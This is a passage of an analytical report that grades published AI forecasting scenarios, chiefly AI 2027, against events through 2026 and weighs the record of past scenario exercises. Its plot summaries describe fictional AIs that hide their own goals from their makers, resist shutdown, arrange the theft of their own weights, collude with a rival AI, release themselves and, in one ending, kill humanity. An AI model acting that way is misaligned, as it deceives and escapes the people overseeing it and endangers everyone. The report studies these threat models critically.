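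The harmful predictions in this history were mostly different from the helpful ones. Vandenberg and others talked of attacking first because they wrongly believed that a Soviet attack was coming soon, and that error made war more likely. The exercises of 1953 and the Berlin game had a better effect because they made officials consider what would happen after a war began. They are better evidence that working through consequences is useful than that wrong predictions are. That evidence is limited, because the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki might have persuaded Eisenhower and Kennedy to avoid a nuclear war without any exercise.

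## How AI scenarios published since 2021 have done so far

Reviewers usually assessed the older scenario exercises decades after publication, if at all. The best-known AI scenarios are at most about five years old, and several people, including their own authors, have already graded them. Three texts have received most of the attention: Kokotajlo's blog post from August 2021, the essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner from June 2024, and *AI 2027* from April 2025.

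### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), also posted as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), Kokotajlo described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, taking his description of the earlier years as given. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

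*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) credits Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like", with four correct predictions: AI that reasons in written steps, better answers from using more computing power when a model runs, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote the post more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the field were thinking about any of these.

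Some of Kokotajlo's dates were more than a year too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that both happened in late 2022. Under the 30% rule that Mullins used, both forecasts would count as wrong because the events came too early. The rise in AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected did not happen.

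Scott Alexander nevertheless treats the post as an astonishing success on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge. A list of highlights can't show what share of the predictions came true, but these examples suggest that Kokotajlo was better at predicting which developments were coming than when they would arrive.

### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner argued that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which together multiply a model's "effective compute" by about ten every year. He extended this trend and called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected superintelligence to follow, and the US government to start its own project by 2027 or 2028.

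Nathan Delisle checked the growth rates a year later and found them roughly supported, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. In mid-2026 another outside grader gave verdicts on eight of the main predictions:

- three were on track: growth in effective compute, a surge of investment (which had gone faster than Aschenbrenner expected), and models that outpace college graduates;
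- one was wrong: that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms;
- four were still open or too early to grade, including the automated researcher, the government project and superintelligence.

The verdict on college graduates relies on benchmark scores, which are easier to measure than job performance. The "wrong" verdict is also debatable. The grader put the best open models three to six months behind the leading companies' models, so they had clearly not faded. One critic replied that a lead of a few months could still be valuable. But Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their secrets to deny the technology to rivals, and such a lead only delays rivals until they can download a similar model.

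A grade given to a scenario can go out of date within months. In March 2026, Jamie Harris's most generous estimate of AI revenue was about $60 billion a year, well below the $100 billion in Aschenbrenner's scenario. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 helps it improve algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI companies into one project, with a single huge data centre. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a fast and cheap coder that outperforms any human.

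Its successor, Agent-4, develops its own goals and secretly works against the company. Researchers find signs of this, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI wins the trust of the government, which deploys it throughout the armed forces and lets it build a robot economy. Once it no longer needs people, it kills them all with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The researchers build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. This gives a handful of people power over everyone else, and they mostly use it well.

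Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They did not recommend either course.

### How confident its authors were

*AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so it is fair to grade its dated claims as forecasts. Eli Lifland and his coauthors did not think the whole story was likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explains that they chose what they thought most likely for the broad outline, such as the timing and the government's involvement, then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs end up with.

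AI 2027 is less certain about its later chapters. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 of the story, AI begins to speed up AI research a great deal, which makes those trends much harder to extend. AI then takes about a year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, or in anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

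They also thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives Kokotajlo's median when the scenario was published as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031.

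A story that always takes the most likely next step tends to finish too early, because a step can run late by much more than it can run early. Suppose a story has five independent steps, each of which most likely takes four months but takes eight on average because of occasional long delays. Adding up the most likely times gives 20 months, but the most likely total is 36 months if the times follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a long tail on the late side. Forecasters can avoid this error by estimating the total separately, as *AI 2027* did with a timelines model.

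### The pace multiplier

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed that the scenario depicted. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall was moving at about 65% of the depicted pace, which they express as a pace multiplier of 0.65.

They used this number to adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and depicted a takeoff that lasts through 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, everything takes 1/0.65 times as long:

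21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about 18 months instead of 12. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Results by measure

The 65% combines measures that gave very different results.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
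|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing quickly | Probably not much larger than one from February 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Already noticeable in early 2025, then rising | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was in April |

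On SWE-bench, real models gained 2.5 of the 13 percentage points that the scenario had them gain, or 19%. Revenue was slightly ahead.

The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published by the AI Futures Project, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's own model that matched the scenario's dates.

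The multiplier for the research speed-up was only 17%, which Kokotajlo attributed mainly to a change in the starting point. Since publication, he and Lifland had decided that AI was helping less in April 2025 than they had thought at the time. Kokotajlo gave this explanation after the blog Second Thoughts misread the figure to mean that AI was giving researchers 17% of the predicted help.

Suppose the forecasters had originally put the speed-up at 10% in April and predicted 20% by December, but now think it was 2% in April and 12% in December. The speed-up rose by ten percentage points, exactly as predicted. But measured from the original estimate of 10%, it rose by only two of the predicted ten points, which gives a multiplier of 20%. Kokotajlo was right that this doesn't mean progress was a fifth as fast. The overestimate is still an error, because a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research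 depends on both how much AI helps and how quickly that help grows.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

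For example, if seven computing predictions are on pace and eight others, two in each of four categories, are at 50%, the average is 73% over predictions but 60% over the five categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a sensible reason to average over categories, since people care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses, and doing so gave them the less flattering result.

The choice can move the implied takeoff by more than a year:

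| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Implied takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February 2026 | April 2028 to December 2029 |
| 65% | Overall figure, February 2026 | December 2027 to June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions, February; overall figure, August | August 2027 to December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 to July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August 2026 | March 2027 to April 2028 |

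### From August to November 2026

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario, and used 75% as its main figure. Some of the increase came from new data. The group had also removed predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and removing a miss as large as the one on SWE-bench tends to raise the average.

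The forecast of public attention to AI was now doing worst. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027, but the survey the group had chosen showed no movement toward that. The group wondered whether it had picked a bad measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, since Congress was holding hearings on rogue AI agents by September, but replacing a measure after a bad result can improve almost any forecast's grade.

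The financial forecasts in *AI 2027* have done better. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July, the larger of the two had at least $50 billion with five months to go. In the spring, Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that valuations had also caught up and were close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. He relied partly on private trading in the companies' shares, which one reader thought less trustworthy than official figures.

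Two November 2026 reports from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, point in opposite directions. In one, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. AI's effect on the speed of progress was therefore now one of the scenario's best-graded measures, after being one of the worst in February.

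METR was very uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Comparing the estimate with *AI 2027* requires a crude conversion, because the scenario applies its speed-ups only to algorithms, which it says account for about half of AI progress. When algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, as they do in the story in early 2026, progress as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.25. If METR's lowest figure is right and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and reality is more than half a year behind the story. By the same conversion, a factor of 1.7 would put reality two or three months ahead, not five. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

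METR's other report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled human up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. It also found that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. A typical run of the model behind *AI 2027* has AI completing tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. At METR's rate of growth, AI would not complete 120-hour tasks until July 2027, even at a 50% success rate, so the scenario looks at least six months too fast on this measure. The comparison is rough, because METR had switched to harder tasks and companies may have better unreleased models.

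### Qualitative claims

Most of the scenario is prose, much of which can't be turned into a multiplier. The grades below are this report's own, based mainly on facts in the AI Futures Project's two gradings.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| In mid-2025, AI personal assistants appear but few people use them | OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and such products struggled to find users | Right |
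| Coding agents start to transform programming in 2025 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualised revenue of $500 million by September 2025 | Right |
| In late 2025, other companies are three to nine months behind the leader | The top American companies were within about two months of each other | Wrong |
| In mid-2026, China begins to merge its AI projects | The AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this by August | Wrong so far |
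| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | They were about seven months behind | Right |
| By mid-2026, the leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | OpenAI and Anthropic were not | Wrong |

The scenario's claims about coding agents are the most impressive, because AI went on to have its largest early effect in coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February. Other claims were easy to get right. For example, the scenario describes companies writing documents that set out how their models should behave, but Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that companies were already doing this when it came out.

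The errors about the lead and about China affect the rest of the plot. In the story, one committee at one company decides whether the world races or slows down. If several American companies are within two months of each other, no single committee can make that choice. A reader of the February grading doubted that any company was in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas. The plot also depends on a centralised Chinese project that steals Agent-2 and uses it to stay close behind. China could still merge its AI companies later, but the race would then begin differently.

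### Outside graders

Unlike Hines, the authors of *AI 2027* have not been the most generous graders of their own work.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review from that autumn, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put reality about a month behind the scenario. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken about six, which is 83% of the depicted pace and closer to 65% than a one-month delay suggests. The review was also too generous, because the scenario gave a SWE-bench score of 85% for mid-2025 and the best real score at the end of the year was only 81%.

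Another outsider, who works in Hamburg on business uses of AI, has followed 53 of the scenario's predictions. About a year after publication, he had marked 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. He reported that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track.

That percentage would be much higher or lower if the predictions were counted differently. Of the 53 predictions, 14 (26%) had been confirmed. Leaving out those marked as emerging or untestable, 27 of the remaining 31 (87%) were doing well. Rating a prediction "on track" also depends on what the grader expects to happen next, which was the weakness of Hines's 66%.

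According to the Hamburg tracker, risks seemed to be arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own in spring 2026. *AI 2027* gives its AI comparable hacking skills in early 2027. But finding software flaws is itself a capability, so the example shows that AI improved faster at some tasks than at others. A scenario in which each new model is better at everything is bound to miss some of that unevenness.

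### How the authors' own dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its authors' changing medians for AGI, some of them reconstructed from old statements.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
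| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later in the nine months after AI 2027 was published. Lifland had found errors in the model behind the scenario, and a METR trial had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Several newspapers reported that the two had postponed their prediction from 2027, but they were comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a large change but smaller than the newspapers suggested.

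In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again, after concluding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. One of the milestones they now forecast is the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median for this went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

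Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him so much. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August they had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

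The answer depends heavily on the starting point. If AI were making programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in one METR study, the same calculation would give 33 months.

Two other methods, based on company revenue and on task lengths, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The group said it had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admitted that its existing views might have influenced its choices. Lifland had seen the output of a simple version before settling on his own figures.

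Kokotajlo told the Senate there was an even chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Less than six weeks later, he and his colleagues had concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones and no AI.

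*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions to the same report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, but many others remained sceptical.

The AI Futures Project is right to revise its forecasts when it gets new evidence, and it publishes its reasons more fully than most forecasters. But its dates moved by two years in nine months and then most of the way back, so they should carry a margin of error of at least a few years. Like the National Intelligence Council in its forecasts of American power, the project may also give the latest news too much weight.

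Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI has not kept moving later, as the dates in some older AI forecasts did. In 2021 his median was 2029, and in April 2026 it was 2029 again, so his estimate of the time left until AGI fell from eight years to three.

The November forecast also applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down, so a slowdown imposed by Congress or the companies in 2027 would leave it untested.

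### What these results can't test yet

*AI 2027* said its forecast became much less reliable after a certain point, and everything graded so far happened before then. A commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which life goes on much as normal until early 2027 and another in which everything changes at once. Getting the first story right would not imply that the second is also right.

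The blog's author made a similar point, writing that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect slower, messier progress would make much the same predictions until AI is very powerful. Lifland objected that careful observers could find evidence before then, and the author softened his wording. Even so, most early results are only weak evidence for one view over the other. For example, a reader might think the two views equally likely, and give results like those of 2025 and 2026 a 60% chance under the explosive view and a 50% chance under the slower one. Those results should then raise the reader's confidence in an explosion from 50% to only about 55%.

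The speed-up of AI research is more informative than revenue or test scores because the whole takeoff depends on it. In the scenario, it rises from a factor of 4 in March 2027 to about 2,000 once superintelligence arrives. METR's estimate for Anthropic, even if right, covers only the very beginning of that rise. It can't show whether each improvement will make the next one easier to find, or whether shortages of computing power and slow experiments will hold researchers back.

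No result yet tests the takeover. The race ending requires an AI to acquire goals that conflict with its makers' instructions, hide them through months of testing, and keep its position after researchers become suspicious. In the story, all of this happens from the second half of 2027 onwards. Correct forecasts of coding agents and company revenue provide almost no evidence about whether it will happen.

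The pace multiplier could make a failure hard to recognise when those dates come. *AI 2027* has AI outperform the best human coders in March 2027. If that month passes without such an AI, a defender can say the scenario is just running late, because at 65% of the pace the milestone isn't due until about March 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but that is a matter of judgement. They could make the test stricter by naming in advance the results that would count as a different direction. The mid-2026 grader of *Situational Awareness* set a condition of this kind when he promised to reconsider his verdict on open models if they fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

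## Whether the past record is evidence about AI takeover scenarios

The misses in older scenario exercises suggest an argument for discounting stories about AI takeover:

1. Past long-range exercises shared certain errors, such as overconfidence, ranges that were too narrow and plots based on the worries of the day.
2. People write AI scenarios in much the same way.
3. Nothing about AI offsets those errors.

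So the paths and dates in AI scenarios deserve less confidence than the stories invite.

An AI takeover could happen in ways that no scenario describes, so the argument, even if it works, doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. The argument mainly affects how people should prepare. A government that trusts one scenario's date and characters might write rules for a single leading company and aim to have them ready by 2027. If it trusts only the general warning, it would want rules that still work if several companies share the lead or if the danger comes in 2035.

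### Were the graded exercises typical?

Reviewers chose to grade famous books, studies with unusually clear claims, or work from their own institutes, and even then Mullins's team could check only a little over half of the forecasts it extracted. This nonrandom selection could bias the record in either direction. *The Year 2000* is famous partly for its bold list of inventions, and bold claims fail more often than dull ones. But people also like to revisit forecasts that look prescient. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser complained that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing hits and pessimists listing failures.

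Overconfidence also varied widely. Kahn and Wiener's list was badly overconfident on most readings, but Tetlock's forecasters were well calibrated over 25 years. Muehlhauser checked the common claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance about five years ahead, and found that accuracy did fall, but by less than he had assumed.

Selection of which forecasts to review is a less convincing explanation for errors that appear in unrelated fields. Dutch traffic modellers, American energy forecasters and security analysts used different methods for different clients, yet in each field many of them shared an assumption that later failed. The spread among their forecasts therefore understated the uncertainty. This is good evidence that forecast ranges tend to be too narrow. The evidence that long-range forecasters in general are wildly overconfident is weaker, because it depends heavily on which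 forecasters a reviewer picks.

### How far AI scenarios resemble the older ones

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Planners at RAND or Shell would have recognised most of these methods and their weakness, which is that people who comment on a draft tend to start from the possibilities already in it. Similarly, players in RAND's 1962 games could choose only from the options the designers had given them.

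Most of the differences from older exercises favour the AI scenarios. *AI 2027* reaches its crisis two and a half years after publication, whereas most older exercises looked at least ten years ahead. It gives figures for revenue, computing power and the speed of research, and its authors publicly graded it within a year. It also concerns information technology, the field where forecasts did best in both Albright's study and the US Army's.

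But a takeover scenario also depends on claims about what presidents, companies and the Chinese Communist Party will do. Such forecasts have a much worse record. In Tetlock's research, experts on borders forecast no better than educated outsiders. The good record of computing forecasts is a reason to trust a claim that AI will soon write most software, but it lends little support to a claim that a committee will vote to keep a dangerous model running.

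The short horizon helps less than it seems because AI greatly speeds up research in these scenarios. *AI 2027* explains that if AI made algorithms improve 100 times as fast, five to ten years of ordinary progress would take about 18 to 37 days. The last chapters could therefore fit as much technical change into a few months as a long-range exercise from the 1960s tried to cover in total. Elections, court cases and the building of power stations would still take about as long as they do now. The short horizon is therefore a good reason to trust the chapters on 2025 and 2026, some reason to trust the political background of 2027, and little reason to trust the technical details of a takeoff.

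### When AI does the research

The nearest precedent for this feedback is in computing, where Albright saw falling costs lead to more experiments. People still had to do those experiments, whereas in AI scenarios the product does the research that improves its next version. None of the older exercises had to forecast anything similar.

This is a fair reason not to apply old error rates mechanically to a takeoff, but an author who has no precedent to learn from will find it harder to tell which steps are likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their own task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go.

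They also expect the feedback to run into limits. In their example of research running 100 times as fast, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves between five and ten times in a few weeks or months, then levels off. Five halvings would cut the cost to 1/32 of its starting level, and ten would cut it to about 1/1,000. The record of older forecasts can't help anyone judge which of these outcomes is more likely.

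A better reason to expect fewer errors is that today's forecasters have learned from their predecessors. They know Tetlock's results, many have had calibration training, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. This probably helps, but it's hard to say how much over several years, because most questions in Tetlock's later project, the main source of evidence on trained forecasters, closed within six months.

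If the older record is only partly relevant, readers should discount AI scenarios only partly. Suppose a reader, judging by a scenario's arguments alone, would give a milestone a 60% chance of arriving within a year of its stated date, but only 20% of similar past forecasts were that accurate. A weighted average of the two figures is 50% if the record gets a quarter of the weight and 30% if it gets three quarters. A quarter seems about right for a claim about coding ability next year, and three quarters for a claim about how two governments will behave in a crisis.

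### Errors that point in different directions

The AI Futures Project's scenarios show how quickly scenarios about the future come to reflect conditions at the time of writing. *AI 2027* gave one American company a clear lead, but by January 2026 several were close together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, has three American companies within a month of each other, on the grounds that the current situation would probably continue. In July, *AI 2040* said that its authors did not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead.

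Each change was sensible, since assuming that conditions will stay the same often works for forecasts of a year or two. But each also shows how much of the plot came from the industry at the time of writing. The long-running security studies suggest that assuming the same companies and US–China contest is a much weaker basis for a story set ten years from now.

Past exercises often missed sudden breaks, which suggests that the future may be stranger than the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, nearly all the strangeness comes from AI, while companies, newspapers and governments behave in familiar ways. A reader commenting on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* said it may have overlooked one possibility, that the US government would simply take over the AI companies. The reader thought the government had the legal means to do so and noted that Americans had once banned alcohol. But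 a record of missed breaks is not evidence for any particular break. A war over Taiwan or a financial crisis might disrupt the scenario before AI does.

Errors in timing are a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, but not necessarily to move the dates later. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, widened his range in this way. The group's model gave a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That roughly doubled the chance of arrival after 2035 or never, but he still thought arrival by 2030 was more likely than not. Many recent forecasters have underestimated AI, which is also a reason to raise the chance that an automated coder arrives very soon.

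### The case for concrete stories

*AI 2027* describes most claims about the future as frustratingly vague, so it tells a detailed story instead. It argues that describing the whole picture reveals questions and connections that a forecaster would otherwise miss, and can make a possibility seem more or less likely. Definite claims also let people find out years later who was right. The paper asks critics to write rival scenarios, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for the best ones.

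The record supports much of this. *AI 2027* makes claims specific enough to be proved wrong, so reviewers have learned more from it in 18 months than anyone could learn from the 1964 forecast of a data store with "wide access", a phrase too vague to test.

However, detailed scenarios benefit their authors in ways they don't benefit readers, whom they can mislead. Authors who spend months working through a scenario have to confront its gaps and see the alternatives they rejected, while readers see only one vivid path. Even the transport experts' advice shifted to suit the one scenario they had spent a morning on. An author can therefore have good reasons to write a detailed scenario that don't give readers a reason to believe it.

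### Critics of the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a computer model that estimated when AI would be able to replace human programmers. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, attacked the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

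An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 50 months, because 5/0.1 = 50. The table shows how long it would take to reach tasks of about 1,000 hours.

| AI can now complete tasks of | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
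|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 minute | 80 months | 41 months |

Starting about 60 times further back delays the result by two and a half years with ordinary exponential growth, but by only eight months with the superexponential curve. The forecast then depends mostly on the choice of curve, and much less on what AI can do today.

titotal also argued that the model left out important variables. The forecasters had released an improved version shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied, and worried that people were making life decisions based on a toy model.

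Lifland replied that the model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and judges titotal's standard too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and agrees that the curve looked suspicious, but defends using imperfect models.

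A critic can show that this model deserves less trust without offering a better one, but someone who has to make a decision still needs an estimate. Lifland himself used 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder instead of the model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes that nobody had found yet.

Evidence since then slightly supports the forecasters. The doubling time for task length has fallen from about five and a half months in earlier estimates to 3.6 months in METR's latest, so growth has sped up. But this doesn't show that doublings will keep getting shorter, because a single jump to a faster steady rate would look much the same over such a short period.

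### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that their pace will determine how fast the effects arrive. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster without making it unsafe.

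The article builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

Past scenario exercises often support the view that AI takeover scenarios move too fast. Players in RAND's games introduced new weapons without the usual delays, and Dutch forecasters counted on roads that the government never built. This is good evidence against a scenario in which companies everywhere replace their staff within weeks.

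The past record is weaker evidence against a takeover, because some of the dangerous steps need very little adoption. An AI could mislead its developers or copy itself to other computers while the rest of the economy carried on much as before. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much power an AI could gain before many institutions had chosen to give it any. Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to become a central defence against AI risks, and it could also help against a takeover. Hospitals and power companies with better security would be harder for an AI to attack, even if its developers hadn't noticed anything wrong.

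Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's longest task lengths come from tasks with checkable answers, so if the gap persists, extrapolating from them would make a takeoff look closer than it is. But claims about what current models can do can go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is the right way to find out whether the gap persists.

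### A takeover story, step by step

Veld wrote his scenario as part of a training programme for AI safety researchers, with help from Lifland, Kokotajlo and others. He changed two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. In his version, the leading company, OpenBrain, has two close American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, also fights back when humans try to shut it down.

The table groups the main steps up to November 2027 by type of claim. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

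| Step | Kind of claim | What past evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027: three American companies are about a month apart, with China's best over six months behind | Assumption about actors | Assuming no change is reasonable for a year or two |
| China steals the weights of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model | Assumption about actors | Analysts often misjudged what hostile states would do |
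| May–June: AI can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work | Trend extension | Forecasts about computing did best |
| Companies automate whole operations, and unemployment spikes | Date | RAND's players also forgot the usual delays |
| AI-written code kills four hospital patients, and Congress passes a law | Assumption about actors | Governments did less than forecasters expected on Dutch roads, and more on car emissions |
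| September: Agent-4 surpasses human researchers and works against its makers | Discontinuity with a date | Forecasters often got dates wrong, and many expected breakthroughs never came |
| October: Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, then joins forces with a Chinese AI | Discontinuity | No close precedent |
| The President orders Agent-4 shut down after a week of tests | Assumption about actors | RAND's players also skipped bureaucratic struggles |
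| November: Agent-4 releases its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments | Discontinuity and assumption about actors | No close precedent for the AI's part; political forecasts did poorly |

Only one of the nine steps mainly extends a measured trend, and it comes early. The strong record of computing forecasts therefore supports the early part of the scenario much more than the takeover.

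The story's dates are also very exact. Veld published it 20 months before Agent-4 appears in it. Under the rule Mullins used, which allows an error of 30% of the horizon, Agent-4 would have to arrive between about March 2027 and March 2028 for the prediction to count as correct. In the story, Agent-4 emerges, arranges its own theft, goes through government tests, loses its place at OpenBrain and spreads around the world, all within about ten weeks. If the tests took three months instead of one week, most of the later steps would have to change.

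Veld deliberately kept the dates of *AI 2027* to avoid changing too many things at once, and argued that events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. That is plausible for the behaviour of an AI with its own goals, but much less plausible for companies and governments. By 2035 the leading companies could be different, or the United States and China could already have an agreement. A later date therefore makes the scenario's politics harder to defend, even though it makes the timing easier to defend.

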